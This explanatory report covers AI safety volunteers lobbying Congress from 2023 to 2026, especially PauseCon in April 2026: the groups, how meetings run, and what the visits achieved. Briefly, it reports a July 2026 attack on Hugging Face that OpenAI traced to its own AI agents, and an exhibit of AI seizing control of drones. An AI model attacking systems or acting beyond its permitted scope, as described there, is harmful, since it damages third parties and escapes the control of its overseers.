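# Lobby days held by AI safety volunteers in Congress and US state capitals, 2023 to 2026

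## What is a lobby day, and which AI safety groups have organised them?

On a lobby day, a group's supporters visit legislators' offices with a shared message and request. Since 2023, volunteers who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have taken their concerns to Congress and tried to influence bills in California and New York. Participants have described one national event in detail, PauseCon 2026, which brought volunteers to Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026. The other recorded visits were smaller and scattered. Most counts of meetings come from the groups that held them.

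The volunteers worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Many of them expect companies to go on to build superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and think it could cause human extinction. This is an unusual concern to bring to a congressional office, but the volunteers raise it in the ordinary way, competing with other advocacy groups for meeting time. The Arthritis Foundation's *2026 August Recess Guide* (2026) sets out a plan for 250 advocates to visit district offices in all 50 states with "one unified ask", and the Academy of General Dentistry's *August District Work Period* (2026) urges dentists to seek out their senators and representatives in the same month.

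### Inside a congressional office

Each of the 435 voting members of the House and the 100 senators runs a separate office, with staff in Washington and in the home district or state. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, and a senator from a large state has several times that number. The Washington staff handle legislation. A legislative director oversees the work and legislative assistants divide up the subjects, so the person who covers AI usually covers several other subjects too. Junior staff answer the phones and log letters. District staff mostly help residents with problems at federal agencies, such as a late passport or a missing veterans' benefit.

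Felix De Simone, the organising director of the group behind PauseCon, tells beginners in PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* that volunteers who ask to meet a legislator should expect to meet a staffer, an employee who takes meetings, advises on policy and reports back. Legislators are busy with committees and votes, and even a confirmed appointment can fall through. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account, says that Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas only had time to say hello because of a vote. Meeting a staffer is still useful, since the staffer is often the one who will recommend for or against signing a bill. But staffers can rarely commit the legislator on the spot, and De Simone warns volunteers to expect a polite promise to get back to them.

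Staffers also have very little time for the subject. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that closed in 2025, estimated that the average staffer may have 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A former employee of the group reports his estimate in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. It is a guess, not a survey result, and the group was arguing for more money for meetings. If the estimate was roughly right at the time, a half-hour visit could double the attention a typical staffer gave to AI in a year.

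Volunteers can meet with a lawmaker's Washington office or district office. De Simone ranks an in-person meeting in Washington first, then an online meeting with the Washington office, an in-person district meeting, and an online district meeting, because policy staff work in Washington. He adds that Democratic offices are more likely than Republican ones to agree to a video call. His ranking suits volunteers who want to discuss the text of a bill. It is less useful for those who want to speak to the lawmaker, because lawmakers are home in August, holding town halls and meeting residents, as AGD reminds its dentists. An in-person district meeting also takes a volunteer in Idaho only an afternoon, while one in Washington requires a flight and a hotel.

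Most citizens can approach three congressional offices, those of their representative and their two senators. Residents of Washington, D.C., have a non-voting House delegate and no senators, which De Simone overlooks in saying that every citizen has three offices. Offices care whether a visitor is a constituent, meaning a resident of the district or state the legislator represents, because constituents vote.

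The ask is the specific action a visitor requests of the legislator. The standard ask is to cosponsor a bill, which means formally adding one's name to a bill that another legislator has introduced. A cosponsor has no duty to vote for the bill later, and most bills die in committee however many cosponsors they have. But cosponsorship makes it easier to judge whether lobbying worked, because Congress publishes the names with their dates. For volunteers who have no bill to support, De Simone suggests a vaguer ask, that the member make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues about it. An office could agree to that and do nothing without anyone outside finding out.

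### A meeting from request to follow-up

PauseAI's guide is the fullest public description of how these volunteers learn to lobby, though little in it is specific to AI. It is undated, but De Simone cites the Gladstone report, a study of AI risk that the State Department commissioned and that appeared in early 2024, so the current text is no older than that. He had worked on environmental campaigns before, and in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum he recalls meeting about 60 state legislative offices in Massachusetts and California over a clean energy bill and a pollinator bill, both of which passed.

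Volunteers start by looking up their legislators by address or zip code and requesting a meeting, through a form if the legislator's website has one and otherwise by email or phone. De Simone tells volunteers to allow four to six weeks between the first request and the meeting, and to phone if two weeks go by without an answer. He is a little too optimistic in promising that persistence will eventually get a meeting. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* records that his own team, which did the booking for PauseCon, could not get an appointment with every office it wanted, so some volunteers turned up without one, left papers and asked for a contact.

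De Simone also advises meeting an office at least one or two weeks before any vote that the volunteer hopes to affect. With the lead time for appointments, the request has to go out five to eight weeks before the vote, when nobody may know that there will be one. Lobby days therefore suit long campaigns for cosponsors. When an amendment appears overnight, volunteers can do little more than phone.

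While waiting, the volunteer studies the member. De Simone suggests looking up the member's public statements on AI, committee seats, AI bills already sponsored or cosponsored, and the priorities on their website. This helps the volunteer connect the visit to something the office already cares about. A volunteer would talk about lost jobs to a member who works on labour issues, and about hostile states or terrorists using AI to one interested in national security. The committees De Simone names are Homeland Security, Education and the Workforce, and Science, Space and Technology in the House, and Commerce, Homeland Security, and the health and labour committee in the Senate. Oddly, he omits House Energy and Commerce, where the 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws began.

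The meeting itself lasts about 30 minutes, and the sample agenda divides them up as follows:

- Five minutes for introductions, in which the volunteers give their names and backgrounds, say what they have come about, thank the staffers and let them introduce themselves.
- Ten minutes for the issue, told as a story: some context, the problem, how it touches the speaker personally, a solution, and what lawmakers can do.
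- Five minutes for the ask.
- Ten minutes for questions to the staffer about what else is moving in Congress, where the member stands on AI and technology, and what the member's priorities are for the session.

The volunteers spend as long asking questions as making their case. The questions flatter the staffer and give the group information it can use at the next office.

De Simone's sample story is pitched to someone new to the subject. The speaker says that AI has advanced faster than many researchers expected, that experts worry about extinction, and that voters worry about engineered pathogens and hacked nuclear launch systems. The speaker, a parent frightened for a child's future, then asks for mandatory outside evaluations of AI systems, which a bill would require. This request is much milder than the halt to frontier AI for which PauseAI campaigns, and a volunteer who followed the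 sample closely could get through the half-hour without mentioning a pause.

He also advises visitors to build credibility by citing well-known experts, since few visitors are experts themselves. He suggests thanking the member for a past action, leaving a two-page summary, and coming as a group from different backgrounds and organisations, so that the office sees that different kinds of constituents share the same concern.

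Torres (2026) also supplies such material in a printable kit from April 2026, which he built from the resources of PauseAI and another group, ControlAI. The kit includes a briefing paper to hand over and a one-page sheet to keep, with its own 30-minute plan, stock replies to common objections, and advice that he credits to more than 140 congressional briefings. Volunteers from different organisations may therefore make much the same arguments, so when an office hears an argument repeatedly, it may be coming from a single script.

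The follow-up also has a timetable. On the day of the meeting, the volunteer emails the staffer to thank them and restate the ask. Two weeks later, the volunteer emails again with any further information and asks whether the member has decided. After four weeks or more, the volunteer requests a second meeting to discuss what has happened to the bill since. On this schedule, at least eight weeks pass between the first request and the second conversation, so any effect of a lobby day on a bill's list of cosponsors may not show until some months later.

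### The groups

PauseAI US is the group most closely tied to volunteer lobbying. It campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development until someone can show that it is safe. According to PauseAI's legal page, PauseAI US registered in California as a nonprofit corporation on 24 January 2024, with Holly Elmore as its contact. It is largely separate from PauseAI Global, which has the same cause and which, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023.

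PauseAI US employees and volunteers both meet legislators. De Simone reports speaking to 16 congressional offices in his first months in Washington. Volunteers run the local groups, a job that includes lobbying elected officials and that PauseAI US advertised at five to ten hours a week. The network has grown. *Local Group Leader*, a volunteer listing, puts the group in 20 cities, while its fundraising profile reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states. The profile also reports 194 "meetings with lawmakers". The group was active in 2026, the year of PauseCon.

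A group like PauseAI US has a legal reason to rely on volunteers. It is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donors can deduct their gifts from tax, and in return federal law limits how much lobbying it may do. A charity can choose to have that limit measured by spending, in which case a volunteer's unpaid hours in a senator's office don't count towards it, but an employee's pay for the same visit does.

ControlAI lobbies mainly through paid staff rather than volunteers. Andrea Miotti launched it in London in 2023, and it wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. ControlAI reports that its Washington team, led by US director Connor Leahy, has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Ordinary supporters take part mostly by sending messages to their legislators, more than 195,000 by ControlAI's count, and by joining local Citizens Chapters. The group was still active in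 Washington in mid-2026. It avoids taking up related causes. For example, it does not support a moratorium on data centres because it believes this would not reduce extinction risk.

Torchbearer Community is smaller and less clearly documented. Its volunteers contact politicians under a programme called the Direct Institutional Plan, and the group claims "dozens of in-person meetings with politicians" on its *Our impact* page. It works in several countries, according to the same page, so an unknown share of those meetings happened outside the United States. In the US, it has a local group in Wisconsin and is building a network in Massachusetts. It gives no founding date and describes itself as just getting started. With ControlAI it runs MicroCommit, an online tool that prompts people to take small actions, and it credits the two groups jointly with 140,000 messages to lawmakers. Those presumably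 overlap with ControlAI's 195,000.

The Center for AI Policy was a professional lobbying group, started in 2023 to directly convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation, as Green-Lowe described its mission. Its employees held, by their own count, over 406 meetings with staffers in two years. They also held panel briefings on Capitol Hill. The former employee quoted above counts eight, while the Center's events page lists six, from a session on the AI executive order in January 2024 to one on cybersecurity in March 2025. As the money ran out, Green-Lowe publicly appealed for donations with 30 days left. *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported the closure in June 2025. His former colleague also blames the Center itself, chiefly for hiring too fast.

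Sneha Revanur was still at school when she founded Encode in 2020 as a student group called Encode Justice. Its first aim was to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. It now has paid policy staff who do much of its work with legislators. It was one of the sponsors of SB 1047, the California frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and was still campaigning on AI bills at the end of 2025. A meeting attributed to Encode could therefore involve paid staff or volunteers, and only a description of who attended can show which.

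Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, has announced no lobby day but may matter later. It aims to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election, and its paid staff train volunteers who then recruit teams of their own. Humans in Control (2026) describes its work so far as mostly base-building, with community presentations in several states.

### Four kinds of contact

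Groups use the word "lobby" loosely. The organisers of a PauseAI network workshop titled "Lobby against dangerous AI" (*Grassroots action workshop*) asked people to bring only a phone. Participants spent the evening sending emails and making calls through software that connects the caller to three Washington offices in turn. A count of lobbying events based on titles would include this workshop. This report defines the terms below by who does the talking and where, and uses each with one meaning throughout.

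On a volunteer lobby day, unpaid supporters go to legislators' offices on a planned date and present a shared request to the member or a staffer. An employee may book the appointment, write the script or come along, but it is still a volunteer meeting as long as volunteers make the case. A meeting that one or two constituents arrange on their own is a volunteer visit, which differs from a lobby day only in that it isn't coordinated. A video call with a staffer counts as an online volunteer meeting. Stopping by without an appointment to leave a leaflet counts as an office visit, not a meeting.

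In a staff briefing, an advocacy group's paid employees lead the conversation with legislators or their staff. Examples include the Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings and its panels, ControlAI's briefings, and De Simone's meetings with 16 offices. Staff briefings may well do more to change a bill than volunteer visits do, but they don't show an office how many of its voters care about the issue.

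A demonstration is a public gathering and doesn't have to involve meetings with legislators or their staff. PauseAI held one, with a police permit, on the west lawn of the Capitol on the afternoon of 13 April 2026. Volunteers also had appointments with their representatives that day, and some people went to both. In a call or email campaign, volunteers contact an office only by phone or in writing, whether they write each message themselves or send a ready-made text. PauseAI's guide to local organising similarly treats protests, letter-writing sessions and office meetings as separate activities, and recommends the meetings for "teams of committed volunteers".

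Some meetings are hard to classify. A constituent asked for a meeting in Escobar's office during PauseCon but could not come, so De Simone went instead, along with an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, who was attending in a personal capacity and wrote *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. The meeting took place on a volunteer lobby day, but a paid organiser led it and no constituent was present, so by the rule above it was a staff briefing.

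## Which visits to congressional offices are on record before April 2026?

Most of the recorded visits before PauseCon were staff briefings. Nobody seems to have held a volunteer lobby day on AI risk in Congress in 2023 or 2024, or at least none of the groups has published an account of one. People worried about AI visited congressional offices several hundred times in those years, by their own counts, but nearly always on behalf of an organisation. The closest thing to a lobby day before April 2026 was an exhibition that university teams held in a House office building in February 2025, where staffers came to see the teams rather than the teams visiting their offices.

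### One person's meetings, 2023

The earliest visits on record took place in May and June 2023, when a writer who goes by Orpheus held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers. He describes them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a conversation on the forum LessWrong in which hath asks the questions. Orpheus had started work that March at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and was helping it answer a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability. He wondered what policymakers would make of the ideas going into the answer. He consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one fairly prominent person told him outright not to go. The trip was his own idea, and the Center for AI Safety approved it.

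Orpheus got meetings easily. He sent a short mass email to staffers who covered technology, saying where he worked and what he was working on, and enough replied to keep him busy for two months. He doubts that he could have done this with any other subject. ChatGPT was about six months old, and staffers wanted someone to explain the basics. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or the more junior legislative correspondents, with a few legislative directors. Some of them introduced him to two members of Congress.

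He usually opened by describing the Center and the global security risks of advanced AI, then presented his regulatory ideas, including a licensing regime, and took questions. He mentioned loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system, but only as one of several dangers. Looking back, he would have given it more weight. He would also have brought a draft bill, which staffers kept asking for, and a one-page handout from the start instead of halfway through. The paper he had written for the agency was more than 20 pages long.

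Orpheus reports that about a tenth of the offices told him their member might introduce an AI bill or take a leading part in someone else's. He counts roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill, and he thinks most of the trip's value came from finding them. These claims are easier to believe because they are modest, but he names no offices and gives only an approximate number of meetings. He doesn't say whether the Center for AI Safety paid him for the time. His meetings belong with the staff briefings because he introduced himself as the Center's representative and met offices from all over the country.

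### The Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

Green-Lowe recalls that the Center for AI Policy, a separate organisation, began in June 2023 with four unpaid team members, none of whom had any political experience. The first professional hires came that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. He doesn't divide the Center's 406 congressional meetings by year, so unpaid founders may have held some of the early ones. But they would have been representing an advocacy group they ran, rather than visiting their own senators as constituents.

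Green-Lowe says that the Center met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter, for half an hour at a time. This is hard to reconcile with his own total of 406 meetings, which averages about 50 a quarter over eight quarters, for 535 congressional offices. The claim could be true of a core of committee staff and interested offices, or of the last few months, since the Center only reached its full staff of ten in January 2025.

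The staff brought a much more detailed proposal than Orpheus had. In April 2024 the Center published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and create a small government office that could block a system if it found the audit inadequate. The bill also covered legal liability, security at the largest data centres, and reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. In April 2025 the Center rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans by giving more work to private auditors and less to officials. The Center did not ask for a pause, though Green-Lowe wanted the government to be able to impose one.

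The Center for AI Policy also used events to meet staffers who would not have answered an email about AI catastrophe. It ran sessions for Congress on elections, privacy, education and music, which Green-Lowe says were meant to reach new people through subjects they already followed. It held informal happy hours for the same purpose. In August 2024, two people from the Center travelled to South Dakota to learn what residents thought of AI. The Center's list of events includes no volunteer lobby day.

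Green-Lowe's strongest claim of influence is that three offices accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence. An outsider can't check this, because none of the bills passed and he won't name the offices, which would break Washington etiquette. His other examples are public. The Center endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a 2024 bill to help laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check who their customers are. A press release shows that an office found the Center's name useful, but organisations usually endorse a bill after the sponsor has written it.

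At least one potential donor found all this hard to verify. Green-Lowe replied that he would gladly have taken donors along to a meeting, and that nobody had raised the concern before. Federal lobbying disclosures list hired lobbyists but not individual meetings, so they would not have confirmed the visits. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which probably concerns the same organisation under a longer name, lists a handful of outside lobbyists. One had been chief of staff to two Republican representatives, and another had been a legal fellow with a Senate Democratic committee. If this is the same organisation, it was paying lobbyists with connections in both parties as well as sending its own staff.

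### PauseAI US in Washington, 2024

*Gov’t Action Kit* (2024), a PauseAI US funding proposal dated 3 September, reports that PauseAI's volunteers had met "dozens of politicians in the US and abroad" but concedes that the group "hasn't had all that much success with grassroots lobbying". That concession is more credible than most claims in this field because groups seldom write this when asking for money. The number of politicians is less useful because it combines countries, includes meetings held by the project's leaders, and comes with no dates or offices.

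It proposed sending parcels as a remedy. Louis Berman, a volunteer who lives near Philadelphia, wanted to send one to every representative, senator and governor and to the president, vice-president and cabinet, about 600 people. Another 200 would go to news outlets. Each would contain a signed letter, two of Berman's own paperbacks, a booklet of legislative ideas, a postcard of facts, and PauseAI merchandise such as a T-shirt and a baseball cap. A volunteer living in the recipient's constituency would mail it, and other volunteers would then call the office to persuade staff to look inside. Berman pledged $10,000 and hoped to raise $40,000 more.

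He presented the project as education rather than lobbying, and his stretch goal was to meet with a tenth of the recipients or their staff. PauseAI US doesn't mention the parcels in its later fundraising profile, so they may never have been sent.

The group already had a paid organiser in Washington, De Simone, who arrived in August 2024 and had spoken to 16 offices by late that year. He deliberately met members of both parties and concentrated on three bodies that dealt with AI: the House science committee, the Senate commerce committee and the House's bipartisan task force on AI. This focus made sense for one person working for a few months, since a bill usually has to get through a committee first, but it makes his experience weak evidence about ordinary offices with no special interest in AI.

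De Simone went further in these meetings than the sample story he gives volunteers, which stops at mandatory testing. When someone asked what PauseAI US added to the work of other groups, he said the others concentrated on American regulation while he made the case for a treaty. He argued that if nobody can control a superintelligent system, it doesn't matter which country builds it first, and that staffers should think of it as a doomsday device rather than a weapon America could own. To persuade them that a treaty was feasible, he pointed to the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons and described ways to catch cheating, including tracking chips, detecting large training runs and building reporting mechanisms into the chips.

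The first step matters most, because a staffer who thinks that American engineers will probably keep control of their systems has no reason to give up a lead over China, however good the chip tracking is. De Simone seems to have seen this, since he says he spent much of his time on loss of control. He also took care to call a pause "pro-safe innovation" and compare it to government regulation of aviation and nuclear power. He found offices more open to the argument about danger than to the pause.

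He planned to speak to more than 50 additional offices over the next six months and to hold briefings on extinction risk, pausing AI and international coordination, with dozens of staffers at each. It is unclear whether he did. PauseAI US has since published one total for its meetings with lawmakers, without separating his from those of volunteers.

### The Rayburn exhibition, February 2025

On Monday 24 February 2025, teams from 14 universities set up interactive displays in the Rayburn House Office Building. The Center for AI Policy organised the event and described it two days later in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025). Staffers could try AI tools that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and "misrepresented drone deployments". The Center's events page describes AI seizing control of armed drones, which may be the same drone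 exhibit or a separate one. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the displays for half an hour, according to Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director. The Center says that "many" staffers came but gives no number.

Green-Lowe calls this the Center's first in-person grassroots event, which is further evidence that the Center had held no lobby day in 2023 or 2024. This event wasn't quite a lobby day either. The teams came from student AI safety groups and had a shared message, but the Center describes them demonstrating software to whoever walked in, not asking their own representatives for something. They may have visited their representatives while in town, but neither account mentions it.

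The Center did mean to turn the students into lobbyists. Green-Lowe thought an office could dismiss one university group as idealistic, but would find it harder to dismiss 20 that could claim to speak for young Americans. By spring 2025 he had extended the network to 25 colleges and was trying to recruit through national associations of teachers, social workers, psychologists and firefighters. He planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington for a national day of action that autumn. The Center closed before then, and PauseAI US held the first large event of this kind the following spring.

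### Training, online and in libraries

In 2025, PauseAI US taught supporters to contact Congress from home. In *Nationwide Action Workshop*, De Simone (2025) invited Americans to an online session on 5 March, about a week after the Rayburn exhibition, to learn about the dangers of AI, possible policies, and how to put pressure on elected officials. In another workshop announcement, PauseAI said that even a handful of letters to a congressional office can have an effect. Writing letters is a different skill from holding a half-hour meeting, but someone who has written to an office twice knows who represents them and can mention the letters when asking for an appointment.

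Local groups ran their own sessions. PauseAI Pittsburgh held *Stand with Humanity*, a free two-hour evening session for contacting government officials together, at the Carnegie Library on 21 August 2025. PauseAI Phoenix advertised an *Action workshop* to help people lobby against dangerous AI. The organisers don't seem to have published how many people came to these sessions or whether anyone later booked a meeting.

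Volunteers very probably held some meetings in these years. PauseAI US says it equips the leaders of its local groups to set up constituent meetings in their districts. It has more than 50 groups, so it would be odd if none had done so. But it gives no dates, offices or names for any meetings. It gives more detail about phone calls, including about 500 in one campaign against preemption, a federal rule that would override state AI laws. A call takes a few minutes, and the group asks callers to report it on a form. Volunteers who meet with district staff have no obvious reason to publish an account.

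By early 2026 PauseAI was recruiting volunteers to go to Washington. It set a first deadline of 20 February for applications to PauseCon and told applicants that they would meet with all of their House and Senate offices.

### Meetings near home

Torchbearer Community and a musician in Pittsburgh have each described a way to lobby without traveling to Washington, though Torchbearer gives less detail. Its website lists "a network in Massachusetts with seven lawmaker offices" among the things it is building, separately from the things it has done, so the seven offices can't be counted as seven meetings. Torchbearer doesn't say whether it has met with the offices or hopes to, or whether they are federal or state. Massachusetts has 11 members of Congress and 200 state legislators, so either is possible.

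The Pittsburgh case is documented in much more detail. Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony, founded the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition in February 2026 to show legislators that a broad range of local people care about extinction risk. He has since urged AI safety supporters in other cities to do the same. His method is to sign up a few local organisations, list them on a simple website, and phone the nearest congressional district office to ask for an in-person meeting. He had expected to need at least 15 member organisations to be taken seriously. The League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the local musicians' union joined early. Recruitment then slowed, but the small coalition was enough.

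Unlike De Simone, Blair puts the district visit first, because it makes a better first impression and because a volunteer can learn who covers AI in the Washington office. With senators, he uses the local meeting only as an introduction and does the rest by video. He says offices can often schedule a meeting within a week, compared with the four to six weeks in De Simone's guide.

Blair's own first meeting, with the staff of a House member he doesn't name, was between February and July 2026, so it may have come after PauseCon. In July, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was attacked, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own AI agents. Blair sent the office news coverage and analysis of the attack, which led to a longer meeting with the legislative assistant who handles AI. He has kept sending updates. A local volunteer can do this as well as a professional, and an office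 is more likely to open an email from someone it already knows.

Blair spends two to six hours a week on the coalition and thinks that someone who avoided his mistakes could get from founding a group to a first meeting in about a month. He acknowledges that this rests on a single case, and that no law or public statement has resulted from it. The first staffer he met was already worried about extinction and had been urging the member to take it more seriously, so the meeting did little to test whether a volunteer can win over a sceptical office. Another local office had not answered his request.

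## What happened when volunteers went to Congress in April 2026, and later that year?

In April 2026, Felix De Simone of PauseAI US arranged meetings with congressional staffers for at least 60 volunteers at PauseCon in Washington, and close to 100 people attended a rally outside the Capitol. Nobody seems to have held another volunteer lobby day on AI risk in Congress between then and early October, although AI was in the news far more by the autumn than in the spring.

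Two attendees have written about PauseCon. De Simone's *A future worth fighting for* briefly covers attendance before giving the text of his speech at the rally. The longer account, by the employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who went with him to Representative Veronica Escobar's office, is the source of nearly everything on record about the meetings. The employee was not a typical volunteer. He had worked on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's leaders about the danger of superintelligence, so he had more practice than most in explaining the subject. He was also delighted with the event. Having followed arguments about PauseAI online, he had expected to disagree with the group more than he did.

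### Applications

PauseAI US called PauseCon its first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying and its biggest event of the year. In its online invitation, *PauseCon US*, the group promised workshops on political change, meetings with participants' legislators, and its largest demonstration so far. The application deadline was at the top of the group's February newsletter, according to *PauseAI US*, Reletter's index of the newsletter's issues.

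The first-round deadline, 20 February, was 52 days before the first meetings. By his own rule of allowing four to six weeks, De Simone had about ten days to choose participants, look up their districts and start writing to offices. He would have had less time for anyone who applied in a later round. PauseAI US doesn't seem to have published how many people applied or whether it turned any away.

People who could only stay until Monday could still take part. The organisers kept Tuesday as a spillover day and promised to try to fit all of these volunteers' meetings into Monday. For people who couldn't travel, they suggested phoning or emailing their representatives, donating, or joining a local group.

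### The weekend of training

Saturday 11 April was for flying in, seeing the city and having dinner together. Participants also met informally at some point to make signs for the rally. The organisers set aside all of Sunday for training and preparing for the next two days' meetings.

Volunteers who run local groups gave talks about their work. They came from New York and California, but also from Boise, Idaho, and Anchorage, Alaska. One had gone to a music festival to talk to people waiting in line, and many in the audience immediately started planning to do the same. Another had set up a table with a petition and a banner mentioning AI. Passers-by asked whether the table was for or against AI, and many signed as soon as they heard it was against.

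A third speaker had kept contacting his representative's office for weeks until the staff "got on board". His story is the most relevant to lobbying because it shows a volunteer winning over an office through persistence before PauseCon. The MIRI employee doesn't name the representative or explain what getting on board meant, so it could have been anything from a cosponsorship to a friendly email.

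In the lobbying workshop, the organisers told volunteers to start by asking for a global treaty, to stay nonviolent and within the law, and to be frank about their fears. They spent several slides on the Overton window, the range of policies people consider respectable to propose at a given time. PauseAI US wants to move that window until a treaty is a mainstream idea. On this theory, a half-hour meeting in which a constituent calmly asks a staffer for a treaty does some good even if the office commits to nothing, which makes it difficult for a lobby day to fail.

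Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, recommended "moralizing, confrontational advocacy" in a talk. The MIRI employee found this hard to reconcile with the rest of the training, which was about polite, professional conversation with policymakers. The two approaches may conflict less than they seem to, since a group can denounce AI companies in public and still be courteous to a legislative assistant. The employee adds that nobody at the workshop encouraged volunteers to shout at people on social media.

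Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a guest speaker, told volunteers to present their proposals as common sense and described how he had calmed a contemptuous staffer by agreeing that America shouldn't pause alone. He preferred the phrase "multilateral agreement" to "treaty", because a treaty in the American sense needs the Senate's consent. The MIRI employee thought this was good advice for a think-tank expert but unnecessary for a worried constituent. He told De Simone so afterwards and also pointed out that "treaty" is short enough to fit on a sign.

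Volunteers also learned that the group doesn't work with AI companies and cautiously supports some forms of technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The position on safety research started an argument when the MIRI employee's account appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter called such grudging support a terrible mistake, arguing that companies will probably build very powerful AI whether or not a few worried people hold back, and that someone has to work out how to make it safe. The MIRI employee replied that he supports many kinds of safety research himself, but that some work under that label mainly makes AI more capable. He guessed that PauseAI's leaders had similar reasons for caution. A well-informed staffer could easily have raised the same objection with a volunteer, and saying that the group's support was cautious would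 not have answered it well.

### Who went, and who arranged it

De Simone did the booking for everyone. The MIRI employee puts the number at "at least sixty people plus cancellations", which probably means that others had signed up and then dropped out. The number of meetings could be different, because several volunteers from one state could share a meeting with a senator's staff, and one volunteer could have three meetings. De Simone mentions "dozens" of advocates from 18 states, which is consistent with sixty.

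If sixty people from 18 states had met with all of their House and Senate offices, they would have visited up to 96 offices, 36 in the Senate and 60 in the House. The total would be lower if some volunteers lived in the same district. De Simone could not book meetings with all of them, so volunteers dropped in on some. Neither he nor the MIRI employee has published a list of the offices that agreed to a meeting.

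Some people at PauseCon had no legislator to lobby. The MIRI employee met participants from abroad who were in the United States temporarily, for work or for the conference. So more people may have attended PauseCon than lobbied.

The MIRI employee thought central booking was obviously the right decision, but it meant he went home without having practised arranging a meeting, which seemed to him one of the hardest steps. The organisers had told volunteers to follow up after the meetings. Once home, volunteers would have to make their own appointments, without De Simone to do it for them.

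### Five offices in two days

On Monday 13 April, the MIRI employee and another volunteer visited the office of Representative Rob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat and the son of the former senator. The other volunteer lived in the district and did most of the talking. They and several more New Jersey residents then went to see Senator Cory Booker's staff without an appointment. No one was available, but the group got a contact for a follow-up.

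On Tuesday he and several others met a staffer for New Jersey's other senator, Andy Kim. He then had to hurry to the House offices on the far side of the Capitol, because the staff of Representative Donald Norcross, apparently his own representative, had asked to meet earlier than planned. He went to that meeting alone. Two staffers came instead of one, which he hopes was a sign of interest. It might have been, but an office may also send two people because one is new or because they divide the subject between them.

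The earlier appointment left the MIRI employee's afternoon free, and he had lunch with a group that included De Simone. De Simone had one meeting left, at Escobar's office, and the MIRI employee offered to help. Escobar couldn't keep the appointment, and she was not the only member to miss one that week. He had heard that things are often chaotic just after a recess. He spoke with her staff instead, and calls that conversation perhaps his favourite meeting of the trip.

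In two days he met staffers in four offices and dropped in on a fifth. He was a constituent or had constituents with him at every office except Escobar's.

All five legislators were Democrats, so his account doesn't cover how Republican offices received the volunteers. Some volunteers at PauseCon must have seen this for themselves, because Idaho and Alaska had only Republicans in Congress that April, and the volunteers from Boise and Anchorage could have met their own legislators' staff only in Republican offices. Any accounts they have written are much harder to find than his.

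Two or so of the New Jersey volunteers told him that a Monday meeting with their representative's office had gone well and might lead to introductions at two or more other offices. He also watched a young man whose voice and hands shook get through a meeting with his representative's office and come out proud of himself. This was probably Menendez's office, the only one where he describes watching a constituent take the lead. It shows that a nervous beginner can manage the conversation, at least in a friendly office with an experienced person in the room.

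### Two speakers are easier than one

The MIRI employee liked to have one person explain AI in a meeting and another explain policy. In one meeting he covered policy while a machine-learning engineer explained the technology. In Escobar's office he described the dangers of AI, and De Simone, who had months of practice with congressional staff, argued for a treaty.

Specialising makes sense when a meeting lasts half an hour and the subject is unfamiliar. A volunteer has to explain why AI might escape human control, what a treaty would forbid, and how anyone could enforce it, and few people can answer questions on all three. The pair can also help each other when one gets stuck. When a staffer asked about PauseAI's dealings with AI companies, one of the pair set aside the official answer that it has none and drew on conversations he had had or overheard among AI researchers and their critics.

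His evidence that pairing works is his own experience. He says he could have managed the whole script by himself but that sharing it felt better. He managed alone in Norcross's office, where the staff seemed no less interested. The visit to Escobar's office is also a poor guide to how two ordinary volunteers would do, because both speakers worked on AI risk for a living.

At the lunch, the MIRI employee also showed De Simone a graphic of statements about AI risk by politicians from both parties, and they printed a copy to take with them. De Simone wished he had seen it while making the binders for PauseCon. The two organisations want much the same thing from Congress but had evidently not been sharing their best handouts.

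### The rally on Monday afternoon

The rally on the Capitol's west lawn ran from 4 to 6 p.m. Anthony Fleming, who runs PauseAI's Washington group, organised it, and a volunteer arranged transport to and from the rally for hundreds of pounds of signs and equipment. By late March, 53 people had registered on PauseAI's sign-up page. De Simone puts attendance at close to 100. If most of the roughly 60 lobbyists were there, perhaps 40 others came just for the rally, but some lobbyists may have been in meetings.

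De Simone's speech was much blunter than the script he gives volunteers for meetings. He asked the crowd to imagine NASA strapping people to rockets it couldn't steer, with a 20 per cent chance of exploding, and said AI companies were doing this with the whole planet. He accused the government of plugging its ears with industry money and told political leaders to do their jobs. To show that rivals can step back from disaster, he cited the American agreements with the Soviet Union on nuclear tests in the 1960s and on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. The United States pulled out of the second agreement in 2019, which makes it an awkward precedent.

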